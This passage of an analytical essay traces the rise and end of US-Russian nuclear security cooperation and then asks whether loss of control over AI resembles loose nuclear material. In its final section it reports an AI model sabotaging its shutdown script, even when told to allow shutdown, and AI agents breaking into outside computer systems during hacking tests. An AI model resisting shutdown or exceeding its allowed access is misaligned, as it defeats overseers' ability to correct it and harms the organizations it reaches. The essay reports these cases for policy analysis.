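Each of these signs had a reassuring explanation at the time. Programmes end when they have done their work, and allies also argue about liability. The 2006 extension was probably the most misleading sign, because Russia complained for years and then signed the same terms. American officials could easily have concluded that the complaints were a bargaining position. Six years later they offered those terms again, but Russia now had more money, and Putin, in his third term, believed that Washington was trying to undermine him.

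Little in the American budget suggested that anyone expected the cooperation to end, either. The Energy Department's main programme for protecting nuclear material spent about $300 million in Russia in 2012. For 2013, the administration proposed cutting the programme's work elsewhere, so that Russia would account for 70 percent of the total.

### From the refusal to the freeze

In October 2012 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that any new cooperation needed "a more modern legal framework", and Ryabkov said the Americans knew that Russia did not want another extension. Lugar thought the Russians wanted only amendments. He was partly right, since the two governments agreed to a replacement on 14 June 2013, three days before the old agreement expired.

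The replacement was a protocol to a 2003 agreement under which several countries were helping Russia deal with nuclear waste and spent fuel. The White House (2013) presented it as a new framework for "long-time partners". The protocol gave Russia much of what it had asked for on liability. Russia could not sue under the agreement it replaced, but now it could take a claim against the United States or its contractors to court if the two governments failed to settle it within 90 days.

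However, the protocol covered much less. Horner and Collina report in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* that Russia took over the destruction of its missiles and chemical weapons at its own expense. Russia also left its Defence Ministry out of the protocol, which ended American help at warhead storage sites and with moving warheads, including the kind of work Kuroyedov had allowed. Paul Walker, a former congressional staff member, suggested that Russia had decided the "meager funds" were not worth foreign intrusion at its most sensitive military sites. Rosatom's work could continue, and the two sides had planned many of its projects through 2018, but Russian agencies took months to move projects from the old agreement to the new one.

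Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. Most of the remaining cooperation ended within ten months, in the following order:

| 2014 | Who acted | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| March | United States | The two presidents' joint working group on nuclear energy and security |
| April | United States | Cooperation under the 2013 research agreement |
| May | United States | Research by Russian scientists at Energy Department laboratories, and by American scientists at Russian ones |
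| October | Russia | Its participation in the nuclear security summits |
| December | Russia | American-funded security work at Rosatom's sites, and American money for radiation detectors at Russian ports and borders |
| December | US Congress | $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for protecting material in Russia |

Energy Department staff could still travel to Russia for national security work, so Washington had kept the part of the cooperation it valued. The Russians ended that part at a meeting in Moscow in December. Arms Control Today's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015) reports, citing an Energy Department document, that upgrades at eight Rosatom sites with weapons-usable material would not be finished with American money. Cohen counts more cancelled work, at 18 civilian facilities and the seven closed cities, probably because that count includes maintaining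 equipment already in place. The department said that Russia would pay for the planned work itself.

A few activities survived. The Americans still worked with Russia's nuclear regulator and at several sites outside Rosatom, and the two countries kept removing Soviet-supplied uranium from Kazakhstan and Poland. They also continued to lead the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism together, a group of more than 80 countries.

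### Was Ukraine the cause?

Most of the Russian experts whom Ibragimova interviewed in January 2015 said that the Ukraine crisis had only sped up a decision Moscow would have made anyway. They were speaking to a publication funded by the Russian state, and it suited Moscow to describe the halt as a sign of maturity rather than retaliation. But several American accounts are similar. Bunn's later paper calls the Russian response to the American freeze predictable, and says Russia had long been sceptical about security cooperation for other reasons. Roll Call reported that the projects had been winding down for some time before events in Ukraine abruptly ended them.

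The budget supports this view. The Energy Department requested $92.3 million for 2015, less than a third of what its main programme spent in Russia in 2012, and its officials must largely have drawn up that request before the annexation. The two figures may not cover exactly the same projects, but the difference is large. The amount fell partly because teams had finished most of the upgrades and partly because of the loss of the Defence Ministry.

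The strongest evidence on the other side is the work that was still planned. In early 2014, many of Rosatom's joint projects were due to run through 2018, and it had a new research agreement with the Energy Department. That same year, Russia finished converting a reactor at the Kurchatov Institute to fuel that can't be used in a bomb. Russia did not seem to be about to leave. Rosatom blamed the end of the cooperation on the American suspension in March of the working group, which it said it had found very efficient, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

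Judging by the dates, the two parts of the work seem to have ended for different reasons. Cooperation with the Russian military ended in 2013, before the Ukraine crisis, because Russia no longer wanted foreigners at its warhead sites and no longer needed their money enough to accept them. Cooperation with Rosatom was shrinking but would probably have lasted several more years if the crisis hadn't ended it. Bunn told The World (2015) that, with relations so bad, nobody in Russian politics could defend the idea that "Russia is a weak country that needs US help to manage its material". Help on equal terms might have been easier to defend.

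The cooperation that continued supports this explanation. The United States and Russia kept removing uranium from Kazakhstan and Poland despite their bad relations, because there they were both helping another country. They also worked closely on the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme. The conflict over Ukraine therefore ended the cooperation in which one was helping the other, but it was not enough by itself to stop them from working together on nuclear dangers elsewhere.

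Bunn thinks Washington was unwise to freeze scientific cooperation first, and wrote in *Russia puts positive spin on nuclear security cooperation* (2015) that neither side should have cut off anything. The case for the freeze is that a country that had just annexed its neighbour's territory should not enjoy normal relations, and visits by scientists are a visible part of those relations. But barring Russian scientists from American laboratories did not make Russia leave Crimea, and it gave Moscow a reason to end the projects that let Americans see how well it was guarding its plutonium. Russia might have ended them soon anyway, in which case the freeze did less harm than Bunn believes.

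### From 2016 to 2026

In October 2016 Putin suspended an agreement, signed in 2000, under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium that it no longer needed for weapons. Russia's share was enough for about 4,250 bombs. Reif's *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* reports that the decree cited "unfriendly actions" and the "inability" of Washington to meet its obligations. The Russian government also suspended the 2013 research agreement and ended the one on converting research reactors. It said it had suspended the research agreement, rather than ending it, so that the two countries could resume work when relations allowed (*Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States*, 2016, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts).

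According to Roth's review, these steps had negligible practical effect because the plutonium agreement already needed renegotiating, no joint research was under way, and the reactor studies were complete. But the steps showed that Russia's leaders opposed even the most basic nuclear cooperation.

Contacts between individuals also faded. Congress barred the Energy Department from contracting with Russia or assisting it unless three cabinet secretaries certified that a threat there was urgent and could not be dealt with any other way. In mid-2017 the department told its experts not to attend a reactor conference in Russia, and some Russian weapons scientists told their American friends that they could no longer discuss these subjects even by email. Bunn warned that American understanding of Russian nuclear security was getting hazier every month.

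On 27 October 2025, three years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Putin signed a law that formally ended Russia's part in the plutonium agreement (IPFM, *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement*, 2025). According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025), a website that follows the arsenal, Russia's promise not to use the 34 tonnes for weapons remains in place, because Putin made it in the 2016 decree that suspended the agreement. The United States now has to rely on that promise without an agreement to back it.

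The last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons expired on 5 February 2026. New START, in force since 2011, had capped each at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). The treaty was not part of Cooperative Threat Reduction, but both had depended on each country's willingness to let the other side see its nuclear work. Russia stopped taking part in New START in February 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, and President Donald Trump called it a "good idea" but never formally replied. Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, which refused to join. Gottemoeller, who had won approval for the navy work in the 1990s and later negotiated New START, said the treaty's "whole value" was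 predictability, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*.

She added that the United States can use its own intelligence to check whether Russia is breaking its promises under the treaty. Satellites can watch missile silos but cannot count cans of uranium in a vault. So Washington probably still knows more about Russian missiles without the treaty than it knew about Russian uranium and plutonium after the laboratories' work ended.

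*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. In July 2026, Russian state media quoted Moscow's ambassador to the UN in Geneva blaming Washington for the end of New START (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). Six months to the day after the treaty expired, a source told Kommersant that the two countries were holding no talks on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

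## Judging whether the cooperation worked

Russia ended most of the joint security work in December 2014. People who defend the cooperation usually point to the missiles and bombers it destroyed, the better locks and alarms at Russian sites, or the fact that nobody stole a bomb. The evidence for the destroyed missiles is excellent, but missiles were not at risk of theft. The evidence for better locks and alarms is fair up to 2014. The fact that nobody stole a bomb is the most impressive result, but also the hardest to credit to anyone.

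### What the money bought

The Defense Department kept a running count of what its programme had destroyed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprints the last count, dated 31 May 2013, about two weeks before the umbrella agreement expired.

| | Stock around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
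| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

The programme also paid for 616 train shipments of warheads to safer storage or dismantling, and for better security at 24 warhead storage sites. A "deactivated" warhead has been taken off its missile or bomber but may still exist.

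These counts are reliable because a scrapped submarine is easy to see. Except in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, they are weaker evidence of what American money changed, because Russia could probably have met its treaty obligations without help.

The security spending matters more for the risk of theft. GAO's 2007 audit found that by the autumn of 2006 the Energy and Defense Departments had spent about $1.3 billion on sites with nuclear material, a tenth of it outside Russia, and $920 million on Russian warheads. The work eventually reached some 210 buildings and 97 warhead storage areas, according to *Securing the Bomb 2010* (Bunn, 2010). *Nuclear security in Russia* (Bunn and Kovchegin, 2017) repeats those counts and adds that they cover a large fraction of Russia's sites but not all of them.

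### Buildings or tonnes

How far the work had progressed depends on what one counts. The 2001 figures come from GAO's 2001 audit, and the 2006 figures come from its 2007 audit.

| | February 2001 | Autumn 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings with at least the quick fixes | 115 of 252 (46%) | 175 of 210 (83%) |
| Buildings with complete systems | 81 of 252 (32%) | 124 of 210 (59%) |
| Material behind at least the quick fixes | 192 of 603 tonnes (32%) | About 300 of 600 tonnes (50%) |

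In February 2006 the Energy Department stopped measuring its progress by the share of nuclear material it had secured and began counting buildings. The work was halfway done by the old measure and more than four-fifths done by the new one. The department had also cut the number of Russian buildings on its list from 252 to 195. (The list included another 15 buildings in other countries.) If it had kept all 252 on the list, the share of Russian buildings with at least the quick fixes would have been 63 percent.

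There is a decent argument for counting buildings, though, because a thief needs only 25 kilograms of uranium for a bomb. An institute with 80 kilograms can lose that much, just as a store with 15 tonnes can. Counting tonnes makes the small institutes look unimportant, but some of the early thefts were from places like these.

The definition of "secured" was a bigger problem than the choice of unit, because it included 51 buildings that had received only the quick fixes so far. The Energy Department's specialists thought that employees were the greatest threat, but most of the defences against employees, such as bar codes and computer inventories, came in the later stage. Smirnov, who carried uranium out of the Luch plant, was an insider, and so were the two servicemen at Andreeva Guba.

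Both measures also depended on Russia letting the Americans in. In 2001 American teams could not enter 104 of the 252 buildings. In 2007 the plan still left out the two plants where Russia assembled warheads, which the department believed held hundreds of tonnes of material. In November 2004 the department had shown senior Russian officials around Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles American warheads. Rosatom would not allow similar visits to its own plants, and it also turned down help that did not require visits.

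### Did the equipment work?

Installing security equipment did not ensure that staff used it. When GAO's auditors toured nine Russian sites for the 2001 audit, they mostly found systems that worked. But at one site, the guards did nothing when the auditors set off the metal detectors, the radiation detectors at the doors were out of order, and alarm cables were exposed where a thief could have cut them. At another, the Americans had supplied heavy containers that could be bolted to the floor, but staff had left some of them empty and kept nuclear material in the old ones.

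The reviewers approved the work at 22 of 30 sites but found that it had achieved little or nothing at six others. At Tomsk-7, one of the plutonium cities, the project team had installed its systems around material of little use for a bomb. Arzamas-16, which had built the model storage system in 1994, was also among the six. The reviewers thought the risk of theft there was still high because the Americans could not get into many of its buildings.

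GAO also reported that the department had no way of checking whether the systems kept working. In 1997 the department had asked the Livermore laboratory to devise one, and Livermore proposed a score based on 30 elements, including access controls and the guards' performance. The department decided that the score was too complicated and took too long to use. So there is no continuous record of how well Russian sites performed, only evidence from visits, reviews of paperwork and expert opinion.

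The best outside opinion came from *Securing the Bomb*, Bunn's series of reports at Harvard. The 2006 edition, on the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) website, concluded that the worst weaknesses of the early 1990s, such as holes in fences and doors without detectors, had largely gone, thanks to foreign aid and the former Soviet states' own efforts. In the 2008 edition (NTI 2008), Bunn had "no doubt" that the risk of nuclear terrorism was substantially lower than it would have been without the programmes. NTI commissioned the series and Nunn co-chaired NTI, so the reports were unlikely to conclude that the money had been wasted. But Bunn also kept listing the sites that nobody had reached, and his view of the fences and doors matches what the auditors saw.

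### Would Russia keep it up?

Events at one site accidentally tested whether the equipment would last without American help. The Americans finished their work there in 1998, and Russia kept them out from 1999 until 2002. When they returned, they found the equipment in severe disrepair, and the US Energy Department had to spend about $800,000 to fix it. This was close to a worst case, because Russia was recovering from a financial crisis and the department had made no plan for maintenance. In April 2007 the two governments agreed on a plan under which Russia would preserve the equipment on its own, according to the department's nuclear weapons agency (NNSA 2007).

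Congress wanted Russia to take over completely by the start of 2013. In a December 2010 audit, GAO found considerable progress on security but doubted that Russia's leaders were committed to the cooperation and thought the deadline was unrealistic. Congress moved the deadline to 2018. GAO also wanted the Americans to find out how much Russia planned to spend on security. Five years later, American officials told GAO that Russia considered this information very sensitive and had been reluctant to share it.

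Upkeep at the sites improved before Russia ended the work. American project teams rated each of 25 sites as low, medium or high on seven aspects of upkeep, such as training, maintenance and testing. Between the ratings GAO reported in 2010 and the last round, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half, according to GAO's 2020 audit. Many sites still had low ratings. The teams had spent years on the projects, which could have biased their ratings, but they wrote frankly about their worries after the work ended.

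### The disaster that did not happen

Hecker makes the largest claim for the cooperation in his epilogue to *Doomed to Cooperate*, where he writes that "none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came to pass". He says there was no disaster, no serious accident, no weapon stolen or sold, "only minimal loss of nuclear material", and limited leakage of know-how.

The last two items do not quite fit the first sentence, because loss of material was one of the fears and some material was lost. Nobody can verify "minimal" either, since many plants had no reliable count to compare with. The claim about weapons is much stronger, because warheads have serial numbers and a stolen one would probably have come to light in 25 years. But even a perfect 25-year record is weaker evidence about the danger than it seems.

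1. Suppose that each year there is the same chance, *p*, that someone steals a warhead.
2. The chance of getting through one year without a theft is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through 25 years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 25 times, or (1 − *p*)²⁵.
3. If *p* is 11.3 percent, this comes to 5 percent. A higher *p* would make a clean record even less likely, so by the usual 95 percent standard the record rules out anything above about 11 percent a year.

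| Yearly chance of a theft | Chance of 25 years without one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 78% |
| 2% | 60% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 11.3% | 5% |

A yearly danger of 5 percent would have been alarming, and it would still have produced a clean record more than a quarter of the time. Showing in this way that the danger was below 1 percent a year would take a clean record of almost 300 years. The yearly danger was not constant, and was presumably highest in the early 1990s, but allowing for this does not help much, because a clean record only limits the total danger over the whole period, however it was spread.

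The record is even weaker evidence of whether American help made the difference. Suppose the danger would have been 4 percent a year without help and 1 percent with it. The chance of a clean record would be 36 percent without help and 78 percent with it. Someone who had thought it equally likely that the help worked this well or did nothing should now think it about two-thirds likely that it worked. That is a modest shift for a programme that would have cut the danger by three-quarters. A supporter who called the programme a great success story admitted to The Foreign Service Journal (2007), "I can't prove a negative."

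The programme could be worth the money without proof that it had prevented a nuclear explosion. The security work had cost about $2.2 billion by 2006. If an explosion in a city would do $1 trillion of damage, the spending paid for itself if it lowered the total chance of one by a little over a fifth of a percentage point, a change too small to detect in any plausible record. This calculation assumes that Russia would not have done the same work with its own money, which is another form of the old objection that money is fungible.

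### Who or what prevented it?

Besides American help, the main possible explanations are Russia's own guards and police, a shortage of buyers, and a danger that was never as great as people feared.

The case for American help is strongest at the research institutes and the navy. The early thefts with a known source came from the Luch plant, a naval base and the Obninsk institute, and none came from a warhead plant or a weapons laboratory. American work went mostly to the same kinds of places. By February 2001 the Americans had finished systems in 51 of 89 civilian buildings and 21 of 36 naval fuel buildings, but in only 9 of 127 buildings in the weapons complex. The site that fell into disrepair after 1998 also suggests that some institutes would not have bought or maintained such equipment themselves. *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* (Podvig, 2009) still described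 the more than 20 research institutes with weapon-grade material, only two of them in closed cities, as probably Russia's most pressing security problem.

The timing fits this explanation poorly. The police seized kilograms of uranium between 1992 and 1994, whereas the later case cited in GAO's 2007 audit involved about 100 grams, which a Russian was trying to sell in Georgia. If large thefts did stop after 1994, they stopped when the laboratories had protected only a single building in Moscow. Even in 2001, complete American systems covered only 14 percent of the material. The thefts may also have continued undetected, in which case there would be no decline to explain.

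Russia's own control of its warheads best explains why they stayed safe. Russia had apparently brought all its tactical weapons home by July 1992, within weeks of signing the umbrella agreement, so American aid can have had little to do with their return. The Defense Department did not begin helping with security at warhead sites until 1995, and 35 of the 97 sites were still waiting for their upgrades in the autumn of 2006. Some of the largest stocks of nuclear material also went without American protection for many years or permanently. In November 2008, NNSA announced that it had finished work on a store at Mayak holding tens of tonnes of weapons-grade material, the largest it had completed (NNSA 2008). The two warhead assembly plants never took part. If American equipment had been all that prevented a disaster in Russia, we would expect one to have happened at these sites.

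However, Moscow probably kept the Americans out of the places it guarded best. The good record of those places therefore shows that Russian guards could protect a closed city, but it is little evidence of what would have happened at a reactor building off a Moscow street, where some windows had no bars. Russian control also varied over time, and was weakest when inflation and late wages gave employees like Smirnov a reason to steal. Bunn and Kovchegin list Russia's economic recovery alongside foreign cooperation and Russia's own efforts as causes of the improvement, and report that nuclear staff now get reasonable wages on time. Regular pay quite possibly prevented more thefts than cameras did.

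The evidence for a shortage of buyers comes from the sellers whom police caught. Neither Smirnov nor the man in Georgia had found a customer, and the supposed buyers in the Munich case were German agents. This sample is biased, because a thief who found a real and discreet buyer would be the least likely to get caught. There was also some demand. Anatoly Safonov, a former acting head of the FSB who was then Putin's envoy on counterterrorism, said that Russia had evidence of terrorists' "steady interest" in getting nuclear weapons or their components. A shortage of buyers could explain why stolen material never became a bomb, but it did not prevent the thefts of the early 1990s.

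The remaining possibility is that the West exaggerated the danger. It probably did exaggerate the risk that scientists would leave, which Hecker himself thought had always been small. Russian officials have said that the danger of losing nuclear material was exaggerated too. Bunn and Kovchegin cite the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, who claimed in 2004 that Russia had never lost even a gram, but the thefts of the early 1990s show that this was false.

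American help therefore probably mattered most for the uranium and plutonium in poor institutes and naval stores, where the danger was real and Russia was least able to deal with it. It probably mattered less for the warheads, which Russian guards did most to protect, and for the scientists, who mostly stayed because they wanted to.

### What nobody outside Russia can now see

When the work stopped in 2014, project staff estimated that it was 90 percent complete at one of the 25 sites and less complete at others. GAO could not calculate an overall figure because the Energy Department's records were incomplete. One site still needed several kilometres of modern fence, guard towers and sensors. Another lost a $1 million project to move its guards closer to the material and a $300,000 update of its alarm software, because Russia withdrew before signing the contracts. Some of the cameras and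 monitors from the early years were already obsolete.

Bunn and Kovchegin describe smaller gaps that may matter more. At some sites an employee could open the gratings over the windows from the inside without setting off an alarm. Russian rules required two people to enter a room with nuclear material together, but did not require them to stay within sight of each other. Russia was also still processing tonnes of weapons-usable material in bulk each year, which gives a thief the best chance of taking a little at a time, as Smirnov did.

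Some things are still known about how Russia protects its nuclear material, mostly from documents and conversations:

- Russia has improved its security regulations, including 11 on which the Energy Department gave technical support. Work with the civilian nuclear regulator continued after 2014.
- Operators have to assess how an insider or an outsider might steal material, and fix the weaknesses they find.
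- By 2010 Russia had closed its last plutonium production reactors and cut its warhead assembly plants from four to two, although Bunn, Malin, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, wrote that it still had more nuclear weapons and material in more buildings than any other country.
- The security services have tightened their hold on the closed cities.

In a few respects Russian practice may be better than American. Russia tests some sites without warning and puts government agents among the staff. One expert GAO interviewed thought that tighter control by the security services might have made theft by employees less likely for now, but that relying on the services could make sites careless about counting their material, which is the only way to find out about a theft that the guards missed.

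Outsiders cannot tell whether the sites follow the new rules. GAO's interviewees thought the fines for breaking them were negligible, and they disagreed about whether Russia was spending enough. They agreed that spending probably varied from site to site, and a few feared that managers would cut security early in a recession because security earns nothing. Outsiders also cannot tell whether anyone finished the fence, whether the door detectors still work, or whether any plant has found a shortage in its books.

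GAO asked to speak to Russian officials and site managers, but Moscow refused. The CIA did not provide the information GAO requested about threats to the material. The Energy Department gave GAO classified briefings, so the American government may know more than it has published. But in May 2019 NNSA told Congress that, without new contracts, it lacked the insight it needed to monitor security in Russia directly.

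Most of what American officials know first-hand about conditions at the 25 sites therefore dates from 2014 or earlier, and GAO's report on what they know is from February 2020, two years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2002, Russia let Americans back into one site after three years away, and they saw how it had changed, but by 2020 few of them had been back to any of the sites.

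## Whether loss of control over AI can play the part of loose nuclear material

In 1991 most senators voted to help pay for Soviet disarmament because they thought the Soviet collapse endangered Americans too. People who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety make a similar argument, with AI as the shared threat. One difficulty is that loss of control over AI is a different kind of danger from loose nuclear material.

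### What loss of control means

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its answers score well. They know what they rewarded, but they cannot simply read the weights to find out what the model has learned to aim for. A model rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to finish them in ways its developers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

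Alignment techniques, which aim to make a model pursue what its developers intend, include training methods and tests. In one common training method, people compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. In a test, testers might give the model a chance to misbehave and record how often it does.

Palisade Research, a group that studies such behaviour, ran a test like this in May 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in 7 of 100. If every copy independently had a 7 percent chance of resisting, an operator trying to stop ten copies would have about an even chance that at least one resisted.

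This was a failure of alignment but not a loss of control, which also requires that nobody can reliably correct the system. The researchers had set up the situation and could still have switched off the computer. Misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with AI, is a separate danger. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign. The group went after about thirty targets and broke into roughly four. This was misuse because people had chosen the targets and wanted the result.

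Loose nuclear material has more in common with AI misuse than with loss of control. Uranium stays in storage until a thief takes it, which is why fences, door detectors and careful counting help. The closest AI equivalent is a model's weights, which a thief could copy. Counting would not reveal that theft, because the original stays where it was. Loss of control needs no thief and is more like an accident with a warhead.

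### Objections to nuclear comparisons

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the usual objections to the analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. AI also changes faster than institutions can respond, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about how dangerous it is.

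Part of the Nunn–Lugar approach does not carry over to AI, because AI has many uses. The Defense Department's programme destroyed missiles that Russia was willing to give up, but neither Washington nor Beijing wants to scrap its AI models. Cooperation would have to make AI systems safer while both countries went on using them. The closer precedent is guarding plutonium that Russia meant to keep.

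The difficulty of detection matters most for agreements that limit AI. Some of the works Hatz reviewed suggest controlling advanced chips much as governments control uranium. But chips are not radioactive, so a radiation detector at a gate would not pick them up. Controls on chips also cannot recover a model's weights once a company has published them.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it supplies concepts, shows what would not work, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they are less help to anyone who wants to copy a success. Success with Russia suggests that something could work with China only if the conditions that mattered are similar.

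### Five conditions, then and now

| | Soviet Union and Russia, 1991–92 | United States and China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the danger is | Mostly in one collapsing state | At every leading developer, in both countries |
| The rival's position | Poor and asking for help | Strong and insisting on equality |
| The race | Nearly over | Under way |
| Who holds the technology | State ministries | Mostly companies |
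| Evidence | Warnings from Soviet visitors, then seized uranium | Incidents at American companies |

In 1991 the danger was mostly on Soviet territory, so American money went where it could do the most good. The risk of losing control of an AI system exists wherever someone builds a capable one. Suppose five American developers and three Chinese ones each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing control of a system.

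1. The chance that at least one of the eight does so is 7.7 percent a year.
2. If the three Chinese companies adopt a technique that halves their risk, the total falls to 6.3 percent.
3. If only the five American companies adopt it, the total falls to 5.4 percent.
4. If all eight adopt it, the total falls to 3.9 percent.

These numbers are invented, and the real risks are surely unequal. If the most capable models are also the hardest to control, and American companies make most of them, then even more of the danger is in the United States. So an American company should use its best techniques itself before it considers sharing them. But sharing helps, and it costs far less than it did in Russia, because a concrete block at Mayak could protect only one trench, while any number of companies can use the same technique.

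The Soviet danger came from a state falling apart, and Lugar could argue that it would be greatest for only a few years. The AI danger comes from companies succeeding and will probably grow as their models improve, so there may be no obvious moment of crisis to push a reluctant legislature into acting.

### A rival that is neither poor nor beaten

Nobody in Beijing has asked for help with AI as Mikhailov asked senators for help with Soviet warheads in 1991. After the US and Chinese presidents met in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the "two leading AI powers" need to work together, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In September the ministry tied continued talks to a relationship of "respect, fairness and equality", in a statement Xinhua reported in Japanese.

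China therefore starts from the position Russia reached in 2012, when it insisted on being treated as an equal. No Chinese government would sign the one-sided terms that Russia accepted in 1992, which may be for the best, since those terms helped to end the cooperation. But Russia's poverty also helped the Americans get access. Russian institutes let foreigners in partly because the foreigners were paying their salaries, and the United States has no similar leverage over a Chinese AI company.

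Chinese companies want advanced chips from the United States, and Washington is making them harder to get. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, which they had been renting to train their models. Three days later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The United States is thus promising cooperation while restricting access to what Chinese companies want, whereas Congress did not vote for Nunn–Lugar while blockading Russian ports.

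The United States and China are also still racing to lead in AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads the American side of the talks, said in May that the United States could discuss AI safety with China because it was "in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). In November he said that American laboratories had to keep that lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. According to one of the studies Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Beijing could easily interpret Bessent's remarks the same way.

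In a technology race, investing in safety can also increase the danger, according to one model in Hatz's review, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Suppose a company will accept a 2 percent chance of disaster with each release. If a new technique halves the risk of any given system, the company can release one that would otherwise have carried a 4 percent risk, and the chance of disaster is still 2 percent. Better fences and locks did not have this effect at Obninsk, because they gave nobody a reason to stack more fuel disks. The effect is a real objection to sharing a technique with a company that is close behind, though it applies just as well to using the technique in one's own systems.

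Some cooperation is possible despite the race. Kennedy's administration told Moscow about coded locks during the Berlin and Cuban crises, and American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988. Both exchanges were narrow, and neither involved giving the rival a complex technology.

### Companies instead of ministries

In Russia, the ministry that signed an agreement usually owned the plant. The rocket fuel was an exception, and the programme lost it because the Ministry of Defence owned the fuel and a different agency had signed. In the United States, private companies own the leading models and employ most of the people who know how to test and contain them. A president can promise China a dialogue, but the companies that hold the useful knowledge compete with each other and with China. The Energy Department could order Los Alamos to brief it on everything, but no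 department has that kind of authority over an AI company's research.

Gilad Abiri, in a November 2026 article for the Chinese news site Caixin, argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would suit the way the industry works, because each government could impose them on its own companies without inspecting the other's. Washington is as much an obstacle as Beijing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he calls superintelligence.

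Companies have one advantage over ministries as partners because many of them publish their research. AI researchers in both countries can read each other's papers the day they come out, while the Soviet weapons institutes could show foreigners their work only after decades and a change of regime.

### How good the evidence is

The Senate voted for Nunn–Lugar in 1991 on the strength of the Harvard study and the testimony of Soviet visitors, before police had caught anyone with bomb-grade uranium. Seizures later helped persuade the Energy Department to pay for the laboratories' work on nuclear material.

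The evidence on AI is in some ways further along. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their own AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Neither company had meant the agents to reach real targets. Both made further disclosures in September.

These incidents meet half of the definition of loss of control. The agents did things their developers had not intended, but the developers could step in once they found out. The incidents resemble the early uranium seizures, which came to about a third of a bomb's worth and showed that the safeguards had failed without showing that a catastrophe was close. The AI incidents are better evidence in one way, because the companies reported on themselves, whereas the Luch plant never noticed its losses.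 But they are also easier to explain away than 1.5 kilograms of uranium in a jar on a balcony. Anthropic blamed tests it had set up wrongly, and a sceptic can say that an agent told to hack something, and mistakenly given a route to the internet, was doing its job.

The incidents probably also persuade Beijing less than they persuade Washington. A senator in 1991 could believe in the Soviet danger because Soviet officials described it. A Chinese official reading about OpenAI's agents learns that American companies have a problem and may conclude that Chinese companies are more careful.

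### Who would be helping whom

American laboratories could offer Russia methods they already used at their own plants. American AI companies can describe a technique and say that it helps, but it is harder for them to present themselves as donors in the same sense, because their own systems have escaped from test environments.

This does not make China the helper, as the United States was under Nunn–Lugar. No comparable Chinese disclosures have attracted the same attention, but this does not show that Chinese developers have had no incidents. They may be safer, have less capable agents, test them less, or keep incidents quiet. In the Russian case, Belugin, the director of Arzamas-16, did not admit until 1994 that theft by insiders was a problem.

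The incidents weaken the comparison with Nunn–Lugar, under which money and equipment went in only one direction. They strengthen the comparison with the 1994 warhead safety exchange, in which both countries had the same problem and their specialists learned from each other. If American and Chinese developers can both lose control of their systems, the first thing worth exchanging is probably an honest account of what went wrong. American companies have already started to publish such accounts.

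An arrangement like this would also avoid the resentment that built up in Russia. But Congress would be harder to persuade, because senators can more easily defend helping a weak rival than admitting that American companies need to learn from a strong one.

### The case against agreements with China

Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. In a July 2026 paper, they argue against AI arms control, meaning agreements to limit AI.

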